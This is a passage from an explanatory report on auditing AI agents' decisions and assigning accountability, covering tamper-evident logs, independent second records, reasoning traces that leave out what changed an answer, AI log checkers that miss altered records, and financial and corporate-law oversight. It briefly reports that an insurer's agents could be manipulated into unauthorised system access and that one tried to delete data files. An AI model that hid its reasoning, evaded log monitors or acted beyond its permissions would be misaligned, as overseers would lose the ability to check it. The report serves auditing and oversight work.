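where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. If someone edits entry 17, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 18. Correcting entry 18 changes its own hash, which no longer matches entry 19, and so on to the end of the log.

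*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs by changing, deleting, reordering or forging entries. The hash chain exposed every attempt, but it relied on a secret key that the attacker did not have. A lender usually holds the keys to its own log, so it could edit an entry and rebuild the whole chain. To guard against this, the system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets a company deposit the latest hash in outside storage that nobody can alter. If the lender rewrites Monday's entries on Tuesday, an auditor can detect the change by checking the log against the hash stored on Monday.

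A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

Entries can also vanish before they are stored. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain of entries is shorter but intact. Shaw reproduced this with a database setting that confirms an entry before it reaches the disk. Over five runs, crashes destroyed the records of seven decisions, and every chain still passed verification.

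The remedy is to store each log entry before the agent acts. Shaw tested such a system with 13 kinds of fault, from crashes to full disks. In nearly 156,000 requests, every decision it returned was in the log. This approach slows the system, however. On a laptop, one customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second. A lender with a million applications a month and 40 logged steps for each would need about 15 a second if the work arrived evenly, but 63 if it all arrived during office hours.

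An auditor of a system like this should ask what happens when logging fails. The system Shaw tested lets the agent continue by default and notes the gap, but it can also stop the agent. The auditor also needs a separate record of outcomes, because the log can contain an entry for an action that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests were logged but never answered, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline.

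### A second record to compare

To find false or missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the agent's software did not write. Zhao gives the example of a signed agent log that lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The auditor then knows to check whether the log lost an entry, the agent sent the email by another route, or a person used the same account. Regulators compare brokers' records with exchanges' records in the same way. In the bakery's case, the credit agency has its own record of the query, and the lender's mail system has a copy of the letter.

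Few agents come with such a record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They built a separate log that recorded everything that passed between agent and model and every program the agent started. In a test on 84 runs, with the rules for comparison fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records.

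The comparison also exposed a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. SWE-agent rejects any model reply that requests several actions at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar problem left gaps in 19 of its 28 records.

A company would probably need to adjust the rules to its own software to get results this good. In an earlier set, the rules flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when they included only the exceptions named in advance. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after reading the records. The method also assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest. A lender that controlled both logs could falsify both, but the model's supplier may keep its own copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved one supplier's copies of 708 exchanges, and all matched.

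### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender may store this reasoning trace. In the bakery's case, it might contain "The applicant's cash flow is too low", which is also the reason given in the letter. Neither the trace nor the letter would show why the agent used the wrong minimum.

A trace can also omit what changed the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and examining the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better, but an auditor reviewing a single refusal cannot tell whether its trace is complete.

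An agent's summary after the event is no stronger. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that such an explanation is worth very little in a dispute, where people first ask who authorised the action and within what limits. In a demonstration Neely describes, an agent could issue refunds of less than $25. An $18 refund went through, and separate software blocked one for $40. The record of the blocked refund does not depend on anything the agent wrote. Neely also reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable for tasks they give to agents. Under such a law, a lender could not blame the agent, so it would need better evidence than the agent's own account.

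People and AI tools that read logs can easily mistake an agent's words for independent evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to explain what happened in agents' runs and to label the evidence they cited. The models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of that evidence rested on anything besides the agent's own words. In all 14 cases where a record contained an invented sentence, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted it as the agent's own report.

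An experiment gives better evidence of cause. The auditor could run the bakery's application 20 times with version 7 of the policy and 20 times with version 8, with everything else the same. If the agent refused 19 times with version 7 and only twice with version 8, the old policy almost certainly caused the difference. This works only if the lender has kept the inputs, documents and instructions, and can still use the same version of the model. The reasoning trace can help the auditor choose what to test. If it includes a minimum of 1.25, for example, the auditor knows to look at the policy.

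### How well AI tools read logs

Companies increasingly use other AI models to check agents' logs, because reading 38 steps for every application would take people too long. These tools are fairly good at describing what went wrong. The three models that Dai and colleagues tested named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs when given the full record of a coding task, but in 17% or less when given only the finished code.

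Finding the exact step is harder. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that eight AI models identified the decisive mistake in only 33% to 45% of 126 failed runs. The researchers had shortened long steps in 108 of the runs, which may have hidden some evidence. In the bakery's case, a tool might report that "the agent applied the wrong minimum" without identifying the search that returned the old policy. The lender could then correct that one decision without fixing the cause.

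The tools are much worse at detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five genuine records, which would overwhelm reviewers if alterations were rare. The researchers had refined their alterations until another AI model could not spot them, so cruder ones would be easier to catch. More capable models may do better, but they cannot find an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

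A company can also fail to use what a tool finds. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI checker scored each test conversation on the agent's understanding of the request, tone and use of personal details. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 conversations, including problems with carts and order confirmations, but the automatic quality gate flagged none of them.

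In a set of 220 conversations, the checker wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or confirmations, but it had no category for them, and 113 ended up under "brand voice". The gate did not use the checker's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. An auditor can find a fault like this by following one alert from the tool to the person who should act on it.

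Another risk is that a checker may repeat the agent's errors if both use the same model, or different models with the same weaknesses. Suppose an agent misreads 100 tax returns, and a checker built on a different model catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20. A checker built on the same model might misread 60 of the returns in the same way and catch 80% of the other 40, leaving 68 errors. The lender may then take the agreement between agent and checker as confirmation that the returns were read correctly.

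In Dai and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs by the same model, 88% of runs by GPT-5.5 and 83% of runs by DeepSeek. These results do not show that sharing a model always makes faults harder to find. But these were coding tasks with a failing test that pointed to the problem, a signal that is missing when an agent misreads a tax return.

### Who should be on the audit team

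Verma and colleagues write that AI auditing still lacks the established tools, measures and expertise of financial auditing. Anyone auditing the bakery's refusal would need help from several kinds of specialist.

A data engineer would match the agent's log with the policy archive, the credit agency's records and the mail system. This can take little programming. Dai and colleagues needed only 15 to 26 lines of code to split each log format into comparable items. Knowing what a format leaves out is harder. Once the team had found the old policy, a statistician could work out how many other refusals to check and how much could be inferred about the rest. An experienced underwriter would notice that the agent had never considered a smaller loan. A lawyer would determine which duties applied and whether the letter gave the bakery the real reason.

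The team also needs someone to challenge its findings. In one part of Zhang and colleagues' study, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, but a second check designed to refute them confirmed only 85. Without that check, the company might have spent time fixing faults that did not exist.

As New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed, regulators need procedures for using specialists as well as access to them.

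### Privacy and storage

A record detailed enough to rebuild the decision to refuse the bakery contains bank statements, a tax return and perhaps personal information about the owner. EU privacy law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. But deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, and the auditor may not be able to tell lawful deletion from tampering.

*aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase the data behind a decision while keeping the log's hash chain verifiable. The chain contains the decision and a hash of the supporting data, while the data itself is stored in encrypted fields outside the chain. When the retention period ends, the company erases those fields and adds an entry recording the erasure. Companies should avoid storing a plain hash of something short, such as a tax number, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

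Companies can also keep the data but limit who reads it. The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of entries and lets a company disclose them one at a time. An auditor could then see the bakery's file without seeing everyone else's. But if the lender chooses which entries to open, it can leave out the bad ones, so the auditor should choose. The system also does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

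Storage is less of a problem than privacy. If each of the 38 steps produced 20 kilobytes of text, a million applications a month would take up about 760 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. A second log like Dai and colleagues' would add nearly three times that amount in the form they stored it, though they estimate that it need only be slightly larger than the original records. Zhao recommends that the second log keep only the fields an auditor needs to decide the question. Neely would exempt agents that only book meetings or draft summaries, and keep full records for those that spend money, make commitments or advise customers.

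A lender can keep some parts of a record longer than others. It could delete the bakery's bank statements after a year or two and keep the ratio of 1.15, the policy version and the decision for longer. An auditor could then no longer check whether 1.15 was correct, but could still see that the agent had used the wrong minimum.

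## Banks: who answers when staff set the rules and AI carries them out

The underwriter who confirmed the refusal of the bakery's loan application took responsibility for one decision. At one large international bank, fraud analysts approve rules drafted by an AI agent, and software then applies those rules to payments the analysts may never see. Reviewing a rule takes far less time than reviewing every payment it affects, but this makes it harder to say who should answer for a payment the bank wrongly stops.

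The unnamed bank is a case study in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), draft voluntary guidance that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published on 10 June. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters.

### What the analysts decide

The bank already had AI systems that monitored more than 80 million signals a day, from card payments to customers' digital banking activity. Its own data scientists and engineers built the agent in three months. The agent runs continuously, rates the severity of suspicious patterns and drafts rules to catch them. The fraud analytics team must approve every new rule before the bank uses it.

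The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025. Some of that fall may have other causes, since the bank had no comparison group. Stricter rules can also reduce fraud at the expense of blocking more genuine payments, and the FSB gives no figure for genuine payments that the rules stopped.

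Suppose the agent proposes a rule that blocks any online payment above €300 to a shop the customer has never used if they changed their password in the past hour. In an afternoon, an analyst could read the rule, look at the frauds that prompted it and test it on last month's payments. If the rule blocked 1,000 payments a day, checking each one for two minutes would take 33 hours of work a day.

But if 900 of those 1,000 payments are genuine, the rule will stop 27,000 genuine payments a month. The analyst sees that number only if someone has calculated it, and never meets the customers affected, such as one who changed a forgotten password to buy a plane ticket. The analyst also doesn't see the patterns that the agent treated as too minor to propose a rule for.

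Analysts approve all "new" rules, but it is unclear from the case study whether they also approve the agent's updates to old ones. If they don't, the agent could lower the €300 limit to €30 and stop many more payments under a rule that still has an analyst's approval. The FSB also does not say how long an approval takes, how many proposals the analysts reject, or whether anyone reviews the payments that the rules flag.

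Unlike a lender, the bank can learn quickly that it was wrong. It sends customers thousands of fraud warnings a day through its app, and a customer who replies "yes, that was me" exposes a false alarm within minutes. If the bank stores those replies with the number of the rule that caused each warning, it can measure every rule's false alarms and withdraw the worst ones.

### Six forms of oversight

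The FSB's draft lists six common forms of human oversight. It gives no example for "human-in-command", so the one below is invented.

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control, with AI helping them to monitor | Staff respond to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot passes frustrated customers to staff |
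| Human-in-command | Decide how much freedom the AI has and set its limits | Managers decide which payments an agent may make |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Shutting down a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct mistakes | A customer challenges a refused loan |

The FSB describes the fraud agent as having a human in the loop. That is true of the rules, but if each payment counts as a decision, the arrangement is much closer to human-in-command. A bank could truthfully tell its board that people approve everything the agent proposes, and the directors might wrongly conclude that people also approve each payment it affects.

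The FSB suggests approving every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, but health insurance is an unfortunate example. Cigna's doctors formally approved each PxDx denial and reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That kind of approval would fail the FSB's test for meaningful oversight, which requires people to have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The fraud analysts have the authority to reject a rule, but their ability depends on whether they see the results of a trial run, and their incentive depends on how the bank judges their work. If the bank rewards them for lower fraud losses while another department handles the complaints, they have little reason to reject a rule that stops too many genuine payments. The FSB recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions.

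People may lack the ability to check an AI's work even when they decide every case. In another of the FSB's case studies, a medium-sized bank uses AI to draft credit proposals for small businesses, cutting the time for a first draft from more than a day to 15 minutes. The AI extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy". If that means up to one figure in five was wrong, an approver who reads only the draft cannot review the loan properly, however much authority they have.

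The FSB also advises banks to investigate when staff consistently accept an agent's recommendations unchanged, which may be rubber-stamping, and when they override the agent so often, or in such a way, that it seems to be pursuing the wrong aims. These patterns alone don't prove a problem. For example, if analysts have approved the last 200 rules, they may be approving anything, or the agent may be proposing good rules. The bank could test this by planting ten faulty rules among the proposals and counting how many the analysts reject.

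For agents, the draft recommends recording important intermediate steps, including the reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data used, and the outcome. Each agent should have its own identifier. The people who designed a system should not monitor it, and the bank should document who is responsible at each stage. With these records, an auditor could trace a blocked payment to a rule, the rule to an agent and an analyst, and the analyst to the manager who decided how many proposals each analyst had to handle.

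### What changed in the final guidance

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. The report keeps 12 voluntary practices, with human oversight as number ten, according to Graham Turner's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The revisions add material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one of the report's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

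The guidance now calls for more intensive human oversight of riskier uses and for firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The fraud bank, for example, might let its agent introduce a rule that only sends warnings but require an analyst's approval for any rule that blocks payments. Such triggers are easier to audit than a general promise of oversight because an auditor can search the log for blocking rules that took effect without approval.

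The FSB also removed its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change also matters for accountability. A manager can usually assume an employee told to reduce fraud won't block every customer over 70, and so may not think to forbid it. With an agent, the manager has to set that limit explicitly and check that it works.

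The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a group of trade bodies for banks and investment firms, warned against wording that might require human oversight of every use of AI. In its July response, GFMA (2026) argued that automated controls, alerts and independent testing could work better than manual checks for low-risk and internal tools. It also wanted boards to focus on strategy, risk appetite and accountability instead of approving individual models.

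The Institute of International Finance (IIF), another industry body, proposed renaming the practice "human accountability and effective oversight". The IIF's *Response to Consultation* predicts that AI may be better than people at watching for rare events. That is plausible, since the students in Epping and colleagues' study missed many cancerous cells when such cells were rare. The IIF also reports that 81% of the financial firms it surveyed in the first half of 2026 used AI to automate or support the governance of other AI systems. "Support" could mean anything from drafting documents to approving models, so the figure does not show how often AI has replaced a human reviewer.

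Both groups represent the firms that would have to pay for more reviewers. Their objection to pointless manual checks is still sound, because reviewers who have to approve harmless outputs have less time for dangerous ones. But the FSB kept the name "human oversight" and strengthened its advice on agents.

Another IIF point weakens one of the FSB's six forms. The FSB's draft suggested that a firm could continue an AI service manually if a supplier failed. The IIF replied that this may be unrealistic for agents working at scale, because firms do not keep enough spare staff to take over. A kill switch has the same problem, because a manager with the authority to stop an agent that handles 50,000 requests a day may still hesitate if nobody else can answer them. The fraud bank is better placed because it could switch off the agent and keep running the rules that people have already approved.

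### British regulators look beyond the human in the loop

In Britain, firms were the first to raise doubts about having people approve every AI action. The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025 with domestic banks, global banks and insurers, and published a summary in February 2026. Several participants said they could not keep validating models in their current way as generative AI and agents spread. Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is often impossible with complex AI. Participants also said agents cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop.

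Several of them wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. In its summary, the Bank reported these opinions without endorsing them.

By May, officials were making a similar argument in public. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. She argued that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. She added that regulators had not designed their frameworks for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated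 accountability rules might be needed.

Breeden gave the example of a customer who asks an agent to book a holiday, which might involve a series of payments to different companies. Asking the customer to confirm each one would remove much of the benefit. But if the agent books the wrong week, someone has to decide whether the customer, the bank, the merchant or the agent's supplier pays. For trading, she raised the possibility of market-wide limits that would slow or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. No single bank could provide that oversight, since each sees only its own agents.

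Securities regulators are working on the same problem internationally. Their global body, IOSCO, published an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026. According to GFMA, IOSCO has announced that it will next look at industry practice on governance, disclosure, record-keeping and reporting for AI in capital markets. Record-keeping may be the most useful of these for auditors, because a supervisor who accepts that people will not approve every action needs good records of the actions taken without approval.

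### The named manager and "reasonable steps"

If people no longer approve every action an AI takes, regulators need another way to decide who is responsible for each one. Britain has had one for banks since 2016, called the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators must approve the person before they take the job. Two regulators enforce the regime: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Senior managers' duties under the regime are separate from those that company law places on directors.

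To hold a senior manager responsible for a firm's breach under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator has to show that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time, and that the manager failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. A few wrongly blocked payments would probably not breach a requirement, but a bank that knew a rule was blocking thousands of genuine customers and left it running might well have broken its duties to them.

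Parliament intended to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it moved the burden of proof to the regulator. Missing records can therefore help a manager, as gaps in Workday's records help that company against job applicants. They can also count against the manager, because a regulator might reasonably expect those steps to include keeping track of what an automated system does.

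If the fraud bank were British and one of its rules had caused serious harm, a regulator might look for evidence like this.

| What the regulator would want to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Had the manager limited what the agent could change? | Dated permissions and approval triggers |
| Could the analysts properly review its proposals? | Number of proposals, time spent and test results opened |
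| Did the bank know how many genuine payments it was stopping? | Customers' replies to warnings, complaints and weekly totals |
| Did the manager act on warnings? | Reports the manager received and what they ordered afterwards |

Most of these records are about the manager's choices and the information the manager received. A perfect log of every payment would not show whether the manager had ever asked for the weekly total.

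No senior manager role is specifically for AI. The PRA expects banks that use approved internal models to make a senior manager responsible for their model risk management framework. Other people may be responsible for operations, technology and compliance, and a fraud agent could involve all of these areas. Unless the bank decides in advance who is responsible for the agent's rules, each manager may be able to cite a colleague's statement of responsibilities to argue that the colleague is responsible.

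### Can a manager answer for an opaque model?

In January 2026, a House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach. One of its concerns was the senior managers regime, under which managers are supposed to show that they understood and controlled the risks in their area, even though nobody can fully explain how some AI models reach their results. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

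The regulators have generally held that existing rules already cover AI. The FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing framework, including the senior managers regime. The Bank of England described its work on responsible AI adoption in a letter to the committee on 1 April. Breeden's remark in June that accountability frameworks may need to change brought the Bank somewhat closer to the committee's view.

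The committee's objection is strongest if "understanding" means being able to explain each output. But the legal test is whether the manager took reasonable steps, and many of those don't require knowing how a model works inside. A manager can find out how often the model is wrong, whom its errors affect, what it has permission to do and how quickly staff can stop it. Managers already answer for things they cannot fully explain, including their staff's judgement.

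The fraud bank's design also avoids part of the problem. The agent may be opaque, but it produces rules that an analyst can read and test before they affect anyone. If the AI model approved or refused each payment directly, the analyst would have no rule to read. A bank that wants its managers to be able to answer for AI could prefer such designs where they work nearly as well as direct decisions. The advantage shrinks as rules accumulate, because a person may understand each of 2,000 rules and still not know how they work together.

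The objection is harder to answer when the AI comes from a supplier. In the IIF's 2026 survey, more than half of the firms could not validate outside models as thoroughly as their own. Most had limited information about the model's design, training data and updates, and could not test its performance independently. Suppliers also add AI features to existing products without telling their customers. A manager cannot take reasonable steps to control a feature they don't know about, but can be expected to ask the supplier and test the product regularly.

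### Who takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described one danger of this arrangement. She argued that people can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

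One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had told the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They received much of the blame, although the panel had misled them. A decision log can mislead people in the same way if it records what an agent requested but not what happened.

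At the bank in the fraud example, the analyst is most at risk of this. Suppose the agent proposes 40 rules a day and one analyst has eight hours to review them, which leaves 12 minutes for each. When a bad rule gets through, the log shows the analyst's name beside "approved". The agent cannot be disciplined, and the manager who decided one analyst was enough may not appear in that log. The regime does not fully protect the analyst, because its basic conduct rules, such as acting with due skill and care, apply to most bank staff.

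Making a senior manager answerable shifts some of the blame to someone with more control. The manager can hire a second analyst, limit the agent to ten proposals a day or switch it off. Elish's argument also applies to the manager if they cannot use these powers in practice, for instance because the board has already counted the savings and will not pay for more reviewers. The record therefore needs to show what the manager asked for and who refused it.

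The argument for naming one responsible person comes from the financial crisis. In 2013, Parliament's Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. If a fraud committee of 12 people is responsible for blocked payments, each member can assume that another is reading the complaints. One person who may lose their career over blocked payments has a strong reason to read them.

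Naming a manager is not enough, however. Earnest's policy also said who should receive certification of new lending criteria, but no employee ever sent any. A named manager who expects no consequences may behave much like the committee. One who expects blame for every mistake may make an analyst sign off on each agent action, which protects the manager and produces the rubber-stamping that the FSB warns about.

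The reasonable steps test deals with both arguments fairly well in principle. It gives managers a reason to act and lets them defend themselves if they did what they could. Its success in practice depends on regulators using it and examining the manager's choices, rather than just blaming whoever signed off.

### What enforcement has shown

Penalties for senior managers under the regime have been rare, and neither regulator appears to have fined one over a decision made by AI. In the best-known early case, in 2018, the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for his response to an anonymous letter whose author he had tried to identify.

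The closest precedent is a computer system failure at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers then had trouble using their accounts. The bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly. He had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready to run the platform.

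Abarca was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because he held a senior post and the PRA criticised him over checks that he had the power to demand. His case suggests that a manager who buys an AI system could not defend themselves with only the supplier's promise that it worked. But his fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's and came five years after the failure, so it is weak evidence that the regime makes managers act in time.

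TSB's failure was also obvious, because customers could not get into their accounts. A bad fraud rule might block a single payment for each of thousands of people, most of whom would try another card and forget about it. Unless the bank counts those payments, the regulator may never learn that a manager had something to answer for.

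## Company boards: what the Star Entertainment and Boeing rulings ask of directors

Britain's rules for senior managers apply only to financial firms. In other companies, directors answer for automated decisions mainly under general company law. Two rulings in 2026 clarified what that law requires of them, although neither concerned automated decisions. One was about money laundering risks at an Australian casino company, and the other about a panel that came off a Boeing airliner in flight. They are relevant because the judges considered how much information directors must master and when they are liable for missing something.

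### What Star Entertainment's board did not hear

In *ASIC v Bekier*, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued eleven former executives and directors of Star Entertainment. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. On 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that two more had breached their duties. He found no breach by the other seven, who were non-executive directors and so sat on the board but did not run the company.

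According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), the case was largely about two problems. The first was Star's relationship with Suncity, a "junket" operator (a business that brings wealthy gamblers to casinos). Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019. Star gave Suncity a private gaming room and kept dealing with it despite reports of criminal links.

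The second problem was that Star's customers used China UnionPay cards to withdraw money for gambling, which the card company prohibited. Star sent National Australia Bank, which owned the cash machines, misleading statements about what the money was for. ASIC says customers obtained over A$900 million this way between 2013 and 2019.

Bekier mishandled a report from the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering. He also failed to manage the risks from Suncity's gaming room, to handle the card problem properly and to bring it to the board. The judge cleared him of two other allegations, one about larger credit limits for junkets. Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, failed to inform and advise the board properly about Suncity. She was also involved in misleading the bank and did not tell the board about it.

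In June 2026 the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). It fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years. They must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs (ASIC, *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, 2026).

Australian law requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same position at the same company. Courts judge this by the information reasonably available to directors at the time, according to the law firm HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance*. The Star ruling means that a board can rely on management until obvious warning signs call for harder questions, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Directors who never learned that Star had misled its bank had no reason to ask about it. ASIC has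 not appealed against the ruling in the directors' favour.

### Board papers and AI summaries

The directors also argued that nobody could expect them to read hundreds of pages before every meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Justice Lee criticised this argument, as Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of AI in corporate governance*. He relied on *ASIC v Healey*, a 2011 case which held that a board can and must control the information it receives, so directors cannot use the volume of paper as an excuse. But these directors won anyway, so the case does not show what would happen to a board that missed a serious warning in its papers.

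The judge also said that board papers, once a modest bundle, had come to resemble "an electronic publishing project", with summaries of summaries followed by annexes, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' article *AI and board reporting*. Directors respond by reading what looks important and assuming that someone would have highlighted anything alarming. Managers have their own reason to include everything, since a long board pack can protect them from later accusations of leaving something out, even if it doesn't inform the directors.

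Justice Lee thought "principled and transparent" use of new technology, including AI, could reduce the overload to some extent. He also thought boards should adopt formal policies on its use, because many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. Directors must still analyse and understand the information themselves.

Later courts need not follow the remarks on AI, because the case did not depend on anyone's use of it. The findings against Bekier and Martin, by contrast, had direct consequences. The duty to control information is firmer than the remarks on AI because it rests on the earlier case. LSJ quotes the judge as saying that the case did not involve "novelty in legal principle".

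The remarks are still useful advice. If a director asks an AI tool to reduce a 600-page pack to six pages and it leaves out a warning, the director won't notice without reading the original. The risk is greater if managers have also used AI to write the papers, because a figure may then pass through two models before a person thinks about it. Sharry and colleagues recommend that managers and directors tell each other how they have used AI. They also warn that companies may have to hand over AI chats in later court cases. A director who asked a chatbot why appeals were rising, and then said nothing at the meeting, would have left a record of what they knew.

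### The Caremark duty in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts apply a different rule, named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's summary, directors can breach this rule by failing to set up a reasonable system for getting information and reports, or by having such a system and consciously failing to monitor it or respond to warnings. In both cases, shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

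Boeing's directors have faced such claims twice. The first followed the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The court let the case proceed because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. Under a settlement in 2021, Boeing made safety a standing item at board meetings. It also created a safety committee and promised to have at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety.

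In January 2024, a panel called a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again on the company's behalf. They could no longer argue that the board lacked a reporting system, so they argued that the directors had ignored warnings in the reports. They also said the board had pursued production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and lawfully.

The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in August 2026. It held that a report counts as a warning, or "red flag", only if it meets four conditions:

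- It reaches the directors.
- It signals illegality or impending serious harm to the company clearly enough that they plainly need to act.
- They consciously ignore it.
- The harm that follows is closely connected to it.

The shareholders spent 95 pages describing supposed red flags, but the court found no grounds to infer bad faith. It worried that their argument would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The shareholders had not alleged that the production targets broke the law, and keeping the targets despite known general safety risks did not amount to bad faith.

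To see how demanding these conditions are, suppose a lender's compliance officer reports to the board that the lending software illegally refuses everyone over 70. The directors note the report and do nothing, and a regulator later fines the company over those refusals. That would probably meet all four conditions. If the officer had reported only a 10% rise in complaints from older customers, the warning might not have been clear enough. If the directors had ordered a correction that failed, they would not have ignored the warning. And if the company's losses had come from a data theft, they would have been unrelated to the warning.

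As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a *Caremark* claim about oversight of AI, and none appears to have done so since.

### A million automated decisions a month

The two rulings cannot simply be combined, because they apply different legal standards. In the Star case, an Australian regulator sued people for lack of care, while in the Boeing case, shareholders in Delaware had to allege bad faith, which is much harder to show. The same missed warning could therefore have different consequences in the two jurisdictions.

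Suppose a lender makes a million automated decisions a month. Its software wrongly refuses some applicants with foreign credit histories, in breach of lending law, and the chief risk officer finds out. The table shows the likely legal position in each jurisdiction, though no court has decided such a case.

| What happens to the warning | Under Australian law | Under Delaware law |
|---|---|---|
| The risk officer keeps it from the board | The officer is at risk, and the directors are probably safe | The directors are probably safe, and the officer is at risk only if acting in bad faith |
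| It is on page 412 of a 600-page pack | The directors are at risk if a reasonable director would have found it | The directors are probably safe unless they read it and ignored it |
| It is at the top of a one-page report, and the board does nothing | The directors are at risk | The directors are at risk if the harm follows from it |
| The board never arranged to receive any such reports | The directors are at risk | The directors are at risk if they acted in bad faith |

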